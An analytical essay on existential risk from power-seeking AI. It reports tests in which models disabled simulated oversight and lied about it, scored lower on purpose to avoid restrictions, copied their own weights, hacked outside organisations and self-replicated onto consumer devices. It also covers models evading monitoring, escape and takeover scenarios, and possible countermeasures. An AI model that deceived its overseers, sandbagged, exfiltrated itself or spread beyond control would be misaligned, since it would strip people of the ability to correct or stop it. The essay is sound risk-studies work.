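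When the report came out in February 2026, researchers had seen early forms of several of these capabilities in laboratory tests. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Leading models could often recognise that they were being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of their abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. In one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server when it had the chance.

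The report found much less evidence that a system could keep operating while people tried to stop it. Models failed at long tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't deal with unexpected obstacles. They couldn't reliably complete some steps needed to copy themselves in the real world, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. A loss of control would also require a system to combine many abilities over a long period, which the report judged to be beyond existing AI. However, its chart of replication skills shows results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models. The report also noted that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

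Events later in the year make the reassuring parts of this assessment look dated. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing, days after OpenAI revealed that its system had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Meta reported a similar case in August. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests. The systems still got into real organisations' computers, which is stronger evidence about hacking than an experiment with simulated oversight.

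In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. If that happened, the agents could very quickly gain computing power, money and social influence. Their physical power would depend on which factories, power stations and weapons they could operate without human help.

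## When misaligned systems can no longer be contained

People can fail to remove a program without losing power to it. Criminals have run botnets, networks of hijacked devices under one operator's control, since the early days of the internet without displacing governments. Sienicki and Sienicki place failed intervention in the middle of their sequence from a local failure to an existential outcome. A civilisation-scale catastrophe and a failure to recover from it still have to follow, and each needs its own evidence. But a misaligned system that people can't remove has time to gain money, computing power and influence, and Carlsmith's disempowerment step requires attempts to correct the system to keep failing as it gains them.

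### From one switch to an unknown number of machines

An AI company can easily correct the problem when it notices that a system it is testing has started to misuse its access. The system runs on a few of the company's own servers, so staff can shut it down. The company loses an experiment and perhaps some weeks of work.

Withdrawing a product is more disruptive, because customers may depend on it, but a company that runs the model on its own servers can still do it. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) cites Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity organisation, who sees commercial models as a chokepoint where their owners can monitor activity and cut it off. Nobody can withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded, although whoever runs it still has to pay for computing power.

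The developer's switch also stops working if a system moves to hardware someone else owns. In ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, describes a system that starts running on an outside cloud provider's machines. The provider could still turn the system off if it knew the system was there. A system is hardest to correct when copies of it run on an unknown number of machines in many countries without the owners' knowledge.

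### Where correction can break down

People first have to detect the problem. A system that hides among ordinary network traffic may be hard to notice, and people can't tell from finding one copy how many others exist.

They also have to work out who or what is responsible. Sabin reports that criminals and governments already use swarms of AI agents for hacking, so an attack by AI agents could be the work of a gang, a hostile state or a system that nobody is directing. A threat of retaliation might deter a state but would not stop an undirected system. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise on this problem, in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend an American response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need for shaping the international response.

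People may know the cause and still not act on it. Someone has to accept the disruption of switching off systems that hospitals or banks rely on, and the people harmed by the shutdown may not be those most at risk from leaving the systems on. Political will would also depend on what the public had learned from earlier incidents.

The last stage is removing every copy. Cleaning 99 out of 100 machines helps a lot, but the remaining copy can spread again, perhaps to the same machines if nobody has fixed the weakness that let it in.

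Failure at one stage makes the others harder. A government that can't tell whether a foreign army or a rogue AI caused a blackout may wait for better evidence while the AI makes more copies of itself.

### A simple model of growth and removal

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose there are N(*t*) copies of a system on day *t*. Each day the number grows by a fraction *g*, and defenders then remove a fraction *r* of the total:

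N(*t*+1) = N(*t*)(1 + *g*)(1 − *r*)

The number of copies shrinks only if (1 + *g*)(1 − *r*) is below 1, that is, if *r* is above *g*/(1 + *g*). If the number grows by 20% a day, defenders must remove more than 0.2/1.2, or about 16.7%, of the copies each day. This threshold is below 20% because defenders remove copies after the day's growth, from a larger total.

Modest differences in *r* have large effects. If there are 100 copies at the start, removing 10% a day leaves about 1,000 after 30 days, while removing 25% a day leaves about 4. If the defenders stopped then, those 4 would grow back to 100 in less than three weeks.

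Late detection leaves defenders with more copies to remove. In the table, the number of copies starts at 100 and grows by 20% a day until somebody notices, after which defenders remove 25% a day.

| Delay before removal starts | Copies at that point | Further days until about one copy is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 44 |
| 10 days | 619 | 61 |
| 30 days | About 23,700 | 96 |

The defenders win in every row because they always remove the same fraction of copies, however many there are. This assumption favors them. Suppose instead that they can clean at most 100 machines a day. They finish in two days if they start at once, but if they start after nine days, there are already about 516 copies, increasing by more than 100 a day, and the defenders never catch up.

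The model also leaves out factors that could help either side. Growth should slow as copies run short of computing power or devices they can get into. Defenders learn, and a single software update might protect millions of devices. But some copies may be much better hidden than others. If 5 of the original 100 are on machines that nobody can inspect, and all the copies that come from them also stay hidden, those 5 become nearly 1,200 in 30 days, even if defenders remove the other 95.

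### Can AI systems copy themselves?

The growth rate for a real AI system might be zero. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested AI models on some of the skills that self-replication would require. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tests took place in controlled settings, and the institute cautions against assuming that models would do as well in real conditions.

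Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, discusses another experiment, in which a self-spreading agent completed a full attack in about 37% of attempts. A population of copies can survive many failures. If each copy could make one attempt a day and succeeded at that rate, *g* would be 37%. Real defences would presumably lower this figure, but nobody knows by how much.

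### Amodei's warning and the replies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, Amodei warns about a more capable version of the agent swarm that broke into Hugging Face. He fears that within a year, perhaps within six months, such agents could control the whole internet through "a persistent botnet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

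In that passage Amodei describes what a swarm could do but gives no probability that one will do it. Hundreds of billions of dollars is also less than the $1 trillion that Carlsmith's fourth premise uses to illustrate high-impact power-seeking, and an event on that scale would fall much further short of permanent disempowerment.

Many security experts doubted even this. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, points out that the internet joins many separate networks, with millions of routers from different manufacturers running different operating systems, so an attacker has no central switch or single operating system to target.

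This is a good reason to doubt a total takeover, but a weaker reason to doubt very large damage. Different networks often depend on the same few companies. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm accidentally grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, according to ETV Bharat. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that his big worry is an industrial disaster caused by an out-of-control AI, not the loss of the whole internet.

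The other main objection is that a swarm of AI agents needs hardware that can run AI models, whereas an ordinary botnet costs its operator little to run. Lee calls this requirement "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". John Thickstun of Cornell University likewise told CBS News that advanced chips are scarce and that AI would need human help to get many more of them.

In October, Anthropic published experiments that bear on this objection. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), a malicious agent could combine the computing power of cheap internet-connected devices to run other AI models. Small models, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, could do many of the separate tasks in self-replication but couldn't reliably complete the whole process. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models did complete it, in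 simplified tests where the researchers had removed some security measures. Anthropic projects that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

Such a system would spread slowly, since parts of the process could take days on weak hardware. If each copy took a week to make another, *g* would be about 10%, and defenders could keep the number of copies steady by removing about 9% of them a day. Finding the copies would be the hard part, and Anthropic says there would be no central point to shut off.

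Outside researchers mostly thought the possibility was real but the evidence for it was thin. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied botnets for years, says he expects self-replicating models to appear, but notes that Anthropic used an emulated network and that the weakness the model exploited was trivial. He thinks AI will mainly change the economics of attack and defence by automating work people now do by hand. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is more dismissive. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), he calls the post an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration".

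The October results weaken the claim that a rogue system must have data-centre chips to persist, but they offer much less evidence that such a system could become powerful. A small model spread over hijacked televisions would be far less capable than the swarm Amodei has in mind, and a rogue system would probably need better hardware to run a stronger model. Anthropic suggests that future systems might break into data centres to get that hardware, but its experiments did not demonstrate this.

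### RAND's options for countering a rogue AI

If a powerful system spread around the world, governments would have few good ways to stop it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures that might have global reach and that the United States might be able to take alone at short notice. He assumes that the AI has already spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat.

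The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how well this would work without trying it. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding would cut its strength about tenfold, so computers in large data centres might survive. Each warhead would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 of them, with gaps between detonations for the atmosphere to recover.

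The side effects could be worse than the problem. The pulses could wreck power grids that people need more than the AI does, especially if the AI has backups or shielded robots. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear attack and launch their own weapons.

Shutting down the internet would aim to stop the AI from spreading further and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

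- **Disrupting the routing system** that directs data between networks. The US government would need control of nearly all the largest network providers at the same moment, and most of them are probably based abroad.
- **Disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses.** This may be more feasible, because 9 of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
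- **Physically disconnecting the main exchange points and undersea cables.** Cutting off the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Disconnecting everything would be impossible on any useful timescale, since there are more than 1,000 exchange points as well as private and satellite links.

Shutting down the internet would do massive economic harm and could disrupt financial systems, public safety and the control of infrastructure. It would also leave the existing copies in place. In the growth model, a shutdown lowers *g* but may also lower *r*, because people would have to coordinate the clean-up without the internet.

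The third option is to fight the AI with other AI. Programs that Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, and they would do less damage to infrastructure, but they are highly speculative. The hunter/killer AI might need so much independence to compete with the rogue AI that people would lose control of it too. The hunter/killer AI's main advantage is that it could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI might have to rely on whatever computing power it could find on machines it had broken into.

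Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so preventing that spread is most important. He calls the analysis preliminary, and it may make the outlook seem bleaker than it is because he leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and anything that requires long negotiations with other countries. Governments would probably try many of these measures first, and he expects them to work better if countries have planned together before a crisis.

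He also assumes an AI that might be able to keep running without human maintainers. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* describes the optimists' view that even the strongest AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would make dangerous attempts easy to stop. This argument is more convincing for factories and power stations than for hijacked televisions, whose owners already pay for the electricity and replace broken sets.

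## How the speed of AI progress changes the odds

In the growth model above, every copy of a rogue system stays as capable as the first. In practice, AI would keep improving while people tried to respond, so a defence that worked against one generation of systems might fail against the next. People's chances therefore depend partly on how fast AI improves and on whether one system or company gets far ahead of the rest.

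### Five kinds of take-off

Writers on AI risk use "take-off" for the transition from one level of frontier AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. Carlsmith separates five ideas that people often combine under this name:

- **Fast take-off:** the transition takes very little time.
- **Discontinuous take-off:** it happens much faster than past trends would have led people to predict.
- **Concentrated take-off:** it leaves one actor or group, possibly a misaligned AI system, with much more powerful AI than anyone else has.
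- **Intelligence explosion:** AI speeds up AI progress so much that capabilities grow explosively, at least for a while.
- **Recursive self-improvement:** a particular AI system improves itself, then repeatedly uses its better abilities to improve itself further.

Speed, discontinuity, concentration and feedback don't always occur together. If capabilities already double every month and keep doing so, take-off is fast but not discontinuous. If a dozen companies all keep up with that pace, it isn't concentrated either. A company that slowly buys up most of the world's chips could get far ahead without any sudden jump. Progress can also be fast without feedback, for example if somebody finds an algorithm that can use powerful hardware the world already has in abundance.

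Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the improvements driving an intelligence explosion could come from a whole research operation made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, not just from a single program that rewrites itself. A system could also improve itself repeatedly without any explosion. If it gets 10% better the first time, 5% the second, 2.5% the third and so on, it will end up only about 21% better however long it continues.

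Other writers use "recursive self-improvement" differently. In a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), two economists observe that some people apply the term whenever AI helps to improve AI, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no humans. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and Anthropic says "we are not there yet". People who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

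Carlsmith thinks all five kinds of take-off could make an important difference, but his argument doesn't assume any of them. Suppose AI improves steadily for fifteen years at a dozen companies, and none of them finds a practical way to make the most capable systems safe. The systems might behave well for most of that time because open power-seeking isn't yet worth the risk of getting caught. By the end, misaligned systems could be doing most of the world's research and running much of its economy. People could then lose power even though they had years to solve the problem.

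### Decisive and major strategic advantage

Concentrated take-off matters most when the leader gets far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one actor to dominate the world. The actor could be a government, a company or an AI system.

The researcher Kaj Sotala uses the weaker notion of a major strategic advantage, a lead large enough to threaten human society with a catastrophe. A system would have a major advantage without a decisive one if it could start a devastating pandemic but couldn't rule the survivors, or if it could cripple several countries' power grids but would lose the war that followed.

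A misaligned system with a decisive advantage could probably make the fifth premise true on its own. With only a major advantage, it could easily cause the trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise, but it would still need a way to turn that damage, or the threat of it, into lasting power.

### The effects of speed

Faster progress leaves people less time to learn from failures. If a system lies to its operators or breaks out of a test environment, researchers have to work out why, develop a remedy, and persuade other developers to use it. A company can recall a product within days, but research usually takes longer. Slower progress would allow more time for this work, though people might not use it well.

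Rapid progress would also disrupt other parts of society. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that when change comes quickly, workers may find it harder to adapt, and laws and regulators may fall behind. They add that political elites might temporarily gain more power and use it to capture institutions. A government could have to deal with a misaligned system, mass unemployment and a constitutional crisis in the same year.

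Finally, speed makes a lead of any given length worth more. If the leader is *L* months ahead and capability doubles every *d* months, the leader's advantage is:

Advantage = 2^(*L*/*d*)

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a one-month lead | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 8 times |
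| 1 month | 2 times | 64 times |

If AI capability doubles every four months, a company six months behind the leader has systems about a third as capable as the leader's, and might still be able to defend itself. If capability doubles every month, the same company faces systems 64 times as capable as its own. At that rate, if a safety technique takes six months to develop, developers may have to apply it to systems 64 times as capable as the ones researchers designed it for.

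How much these multiples matter depends on how capability is measured. A 64-fold advantage in the length of task a system can finish, or in how efficiently it uses hardware, doesn't give the leader 64 times as much power, and the leader may still have the same number of factories and soldiers as its rivals. Rivals can also shorten the lead by stealing or copying the leader's work. But the lead may lengthen if better AI helps the leader build its next system sooner. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Amodei's remark that, for this reason, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

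### Soares's narrow band

Carlsmith's fourth premise could be true and his fifth false if misaligned AI systems did at least a trillion dollars of damage and people then got them under control. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that this is likely. He thinks only a narrow range of capabilities would let a system do that much damage without also letting it kill everyone.

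Soares gives two reasons. He leans towards expecting rapid gains in capability, and he thinks the usefulness of thought can rise sharply while its quality rises slowly. For example, a million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for a task that a million hours by fourteen-year-olds would finish. Developers who had spent years taking AI from rat level to monkey level in some field might then pass the dangerous threshold "in a weekend".

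Soares's main example of a dangerous technology is a microscopic machine that spreads through the world's population and then kills everyone at once. A system that gets 90% of the way to a working design doesn't have a weapon 90% as effective. He thinks the main obstacle to building such things is reasoning well enough, because a system could earn money anonymously and hire people over the internet to do the laboratory work.

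Carlsmith replies that most technologies don't behave like this. The first powered aeroplanes travelled only hundreds of feet, and it took time to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. He suspects that a system almost able to build such tiny machines could already do impressive things. Soares agrees but doesn't think those things would be nearly as powerful as the finished technology. Carlsmith also finds it harder to tell a convincing story of one system overpowering everyone without such technology or the ability to hack into anything it likes.

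If Soares is right, the probability of the fifth premise is higher than Carlsmith's 40%, because most systems that could do a trillion dollars of damage could also permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this view, and replied that he was thinking about revising his probability because the two premises might be more closely linked than he had assumed.

Physical work that thought can't replace, such as running slow experiments or building factories, would widen the band. A system could then be good enough at hacking to cause enormous losses years before it could build a weapon that nobody could resist. Improvement in everyone else's AI would also widen the band, because stronger defenders raise the level of capability needed to overpower the world. The band is also wider if many systems cause the damage, since the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's premise is a total.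 A thousand weak systems that each did a billion dollars of damage would reach it, even if none of them could threaten humanity.

This last point weakens Soares's objection as a reply to Carlsmith's premises, because Soares mostly has a single very capable system in mind. But many weak systems could still be a sign that more dangerous ones are coming, and the time people would have to prepare depends on the width of the band and the speed of progress. If capability has to double three times to cross the band, people have a year if it doubles every four months and three months if it doubles every month.

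Soares thinks that by the time AI contributes significantly to AI research, the world is already in the endgame. Faster progress might determine whether the endgame lasts three months or three years, but he thinks people's chances depend much more on how well they have prepared before it starts.

### When AI research feeds on itself

Capabilities could start doubling much faster if AI took over the work of improving AI. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how much each round of research helps the next.

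Software efficiency is how much AI capability developers can get from a given amount of computing power. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research makes the software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, the total research has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, and that software twice as efficient lets it do twice as much research each month. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next ones take:

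| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

When *r* is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency needs four times as much total research as the one before, but the AI workforce has only doubled, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress slows. When *r* is 2, total research only has to grow by about 41% per doubling while the workforce doubles, so each doubling arrives sooner. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would take about three and a half years. This is impossible, so some limit would have to end the acceleration.

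The table also helps answer the common objection that good ideas get harder to find. In every row, each doubling takes more research than the last, but progress still speeds up in the bottom row because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that in research generally, more people working in parallel and sharing their results can outweigh the extra effort each advance requires.

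The objection is much stronger if the workforce doesn't grow. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a fixed amount of research produces slower and slower growth. They cite studies that find the same for software and AI algorithms, including work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published by the research organisation Forethought. AI progress can therefore keep accelerating only if AI itself adds enough research effort.

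### The evidence in 2026

Today's AI does only part of the research, so *r* isn't enough to tell us whether progress will accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

*r* × (increase in research effort from more capable AI) × (increase in capability from more efficient software) > 1

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. If their product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or computing power. If it is below 1, the effect of each improvement shrinks with each pass through the loop, and the growth rate falls.

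They estimate that *r* is about 1 because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the staff and computing power that go into research have also roughly tripled. They take the third quantity from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI benchmarks. These two figures imply that progress will sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index increases research effort by at least 15%. One point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models.

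The actual increase seems to be smaller. Anthropic staff estimated in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little sign that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. An average of 15% would have required a roughly tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very probably too high.

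This isn't conclusive, because the threshold is sensitive to rough estimates. Their survey of the evidence includes an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year when every part of AI development is counted. With that figure and everything else unchanged, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so 9% would exceed it. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI internally rose 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster and efficiency isn't, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher.

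The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the current figure could be higher. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be getting stronger. In the note for METR, two of them say they can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which the research organisation GovAI published in September 2026, is more alarming. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark. They note that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. They think preliminary evidence suggests that, despite diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate,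 this could compress years of progress into months or less and turn modest leads into decisive ones.

Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The rise is remarkable, but AI's share of the work doesn't measure how fast research is progressing. If that work had previously taken 26% of people's time, and they now spent all their time on the rest, they would get about 35% more done, which is far from compressing years into months. The effect could become much larger as the share approaches 100%, because less of the work would have to wait for people.

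The two papers are compatible, since Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of today's feedback, while Hinton, Bengio and the others are mainly concerned with what full automation would do. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, the second group also accepts that limited hardware, the difficulty of full automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

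### What could stop an acceleration

AI companies use a lot of computing power for experiments, and a million AI researchers would achieve much less if they had to wait for the same few machines to test their ideas. It is unclear how far extra thought can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from AI companies' data, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Some new algorithms may also work well only in very large training runs, so developers would need more hardware to benefit from them fully. Local opposition already limits how quickly companies can add hardware. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected.

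AI may also be good at only some of the research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but can reach only the low-hanging fruit. Progress could surge while AI does the research within its reach, then slow down again. For example, a training run might use half its computing power on each of two processes, only one of which AI can improve. Even if AI made that process use almost no computing power, the whole run would become only about twice as efficient.

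A surge in AI capabilities could still be dangerous even if progress then stopped for years. Three doublings in three months would make AI eight times as capable before anyone had much time to respond.

AI may also improve quickly at only some skills. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming, games and mathematics, than in work where success is hard to measure. A company or a misaligned system could then be far ahead in writing software but fairly ordinary at politics or running a factory. I expect hacking to be among the faster-improving skills, because a program can check immediately whether it has broken into a computer. Rapid gains in hacking could suddenly produce a major strategic advantage, but a decisive one would probably also require the slower-improving skills or control of a lot of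 machinery.

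## Warning shots and society's response

If AI improves faster at hacking than at other skills, people will probably see AI systems break into computers before any system can overpower the world. Such early failures could teach people how to prevent worse ones. Carlsmith calls it a warning shot when a misaligned system seeks power but is weak enough for people to catch and correct it. He expects most warning shots to come from weaker systems, because they are worse at predicting when they will get caught. Researchers may also deliberately provoke such behaviour in environments they are confident they can control.

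He means particular kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying to people, escaping from a test environment, getting unauthorised access to resources, or tampering with the training rewards, and not ordinary mistakes. The most worrying kind is behaving well in tests while planning to seek power later, which requires a system to understand the difference between a test and real use.

### How one failure could prevent the next

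The optimistic argument is that each failure changes the conditions under which people build the next system. A company recalls its product, researchers look for the cause, legislators write new rules, and governments may sign agreements. Carlsmith thinks a frightening enough failure could even lead to worldwide bans that would otherwise seem out of the question. He says these measures, together with better technical work, could well be enough to avert catastrophe.

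The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it can be catastrophic. He hoped they would then not "plough ahead creating systems that keep failing in this horrible, confusing way", and expected them to have plenty of time to work on solutions. He added that there were no examples of such failures yet.

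Even if AI progress is gradual, warning shots will protect society only if weak and strong systems fail in similar ways, so that lessons from the weak ones apply to the strong ones. The people who learn those lessons must also be able to restrain those who don't.

### Technologies that people have held back

Carlsmith offers several precedents for society limiting its use of a technology. Nuclear accidents contributed to large reductions in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, though he thinks these reductions may have done more harm than good. By 2021, nuclear weapons had spread to fewer countries and been used less than he would have predicted in 1950. People have also refrained from human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering, mainly for ethical reasons. More tentatively, he mentions that armies seem to have used chemical weapons less in the Second World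 War than in the First.

Only nuclear power is a clear case of accidents leading to restraint. It shows that the public can react very strongly to a technology's failures, but a country that gave up reactors could burn coal or gas instead and didn't risk losing a war. Cloning never offered governments much military or economic power. Nuclear weapons are a closer match to AI because they offer such power, and restraint slowed their spread, but most of the countries that already had them kept them.

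The pharmaceutical industry may be the most useful comparison for AI. The first company to sell a drug has a big advantage, yet Carlsmith notes that drug companies don't seem to race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation, legal liability and market pressure. These pressures apply to every company, so a careful one doesn't have to fall behind.

### Three reasons for doubt

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks relying on warning shots is overoptimistic. His first reason is that recognising a problem doesn't solve it. Developers may correct the behaviour they saw without correcting the objective behind it. If they penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies that people would detect.

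More capable systems may also give fewer warnings even if they are no safer. Suppose 100 systems would each steal computing power if they thought they could get away with it, and people are watching half of them. If the systems can't tell whether they are being watched, people catch about 50. If they can recognise monitoring 90% of the time, people catch about 5, while the 50 unwatched systems still steal. The developers might conclude that they had nearly fixed the problem. Carlsmith adds that the understanding a system needs to see the benefits of power may be close to what it needs to avoid getting caught. If so, the period of open misbehaviour could be very short or never happen, even if AI improves gradually.

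In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel gives a reason to expect warnings during training. Conquering the world is so different from being a helpful personal assistant that a system learning to do it by trial and error would presumably make many clumsy attempts first, which its trainers would notice and penalise. He is less sure about a system that works out its strategy internally, in simulations that people can't read. Carlsmith replies that he is mainly worried about good behaviour that comes from bad reasoning. A system might help its trainers only because this will let it seek power later, and rewarding the help would also reinforce the scheme.

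The third reason is that some people may use an AI system despite knowing it is dangerous. Carlsmith imagines scientists creating chimpanzees far cleverer than humans. These chimpanzees will design vaccines or win elections for whoever gives them food and entertainment, but they would seize power if they got the chance. In a pandemic, the pressure to use them would be enormous. People who refused would lose to competitors who didn't, even if everyone understood the danger. Garfinkel says that Carlsmith's discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his mind more than any other part of the report.

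### The comparison with climate change

Climate change shows how long people can ignore a warning. Carlsmith points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. Emissions are still a problem. He acknowledges that harm from AI might be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace to its source, which would make it easier to act on.

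An anonymous reviewer of his report objects that the comparison is misleading because many more people and organisations can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. The number does matter. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of taking a dangerous risk, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 5%, the chance is about 23% with 5 developers and 92% with 50. Five companies can also coordinate more easily than 50, and a government can more easily inspect them all.

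But one developer can do far more damage than one country that refuses to cut its emissions. Other countries' cuts still help, whereas one sufficiently capable misaligned system might undo the benefits of every other developer's restraint. Carlsmith also expects the number of capable developers to grow over time unless people actively prevent it. The reviewer's objection is therefore strongest in the early years, when few companies can afford to build the most capable systems.

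The same reviewer expected warning shots to prevent most high-impact power-seeking, but thought permanent disempowerment very likely if they didn't. These views are consistent, because by the time the fourth premise is true, the easier ways to respond have already failed.

### Accidents that lead to bans

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) examine how accidents could lead to lasting restraint. They classify the ways humanity could survive AI. In one, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In another, people ban the research that would make it that powerful. If such powerful systems are built, humanity could still survive because their goals don't lead them to destroy it, or because people can reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do.

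A ban might cover only systems more powerful than today's, all machine learning, or even programming languages. Governments could enforce it by treaty or by controlling the specialised chips that large models need. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to any ban: people disagree about the danger, AI is tempting to build, and nobody wants to stop while rivals continue. They illustrate the first obstacle with a 2024 interview in which Amodei said "we don't have an emergency", only "a line on a graph". By September 2026 he was warning that AI agents might take over the internet.

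Accidents could help with the first and third obstacles. They provide evidence that people find hard to dismiss, and they can give governments an obvious point to agree on, such as a ban on the specific capability that caused the harm. Whether an accident does this depends on three things:

- **Its size.** Large accidents are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen.
- **Its cause.** An AI system has to be clearly responsible.
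- **How easy it looks to fix.** If people can blame human error or remove one faulty feature, they have less reason to ban anything.

Medium-sized accidents can be the most important, because larger accidents are less likely to happen but more likely to lead to a ban. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small accident is 90% likely and has a 1% chance of producing a ban, a medium one is 30% likely with a 20% chance, and a huge one is 3% likely with an 80% chance. The medium accident then has a 6% chance of happening and leading to a ban, compared with 0.9% for the small one and 2.4% for the huge one.

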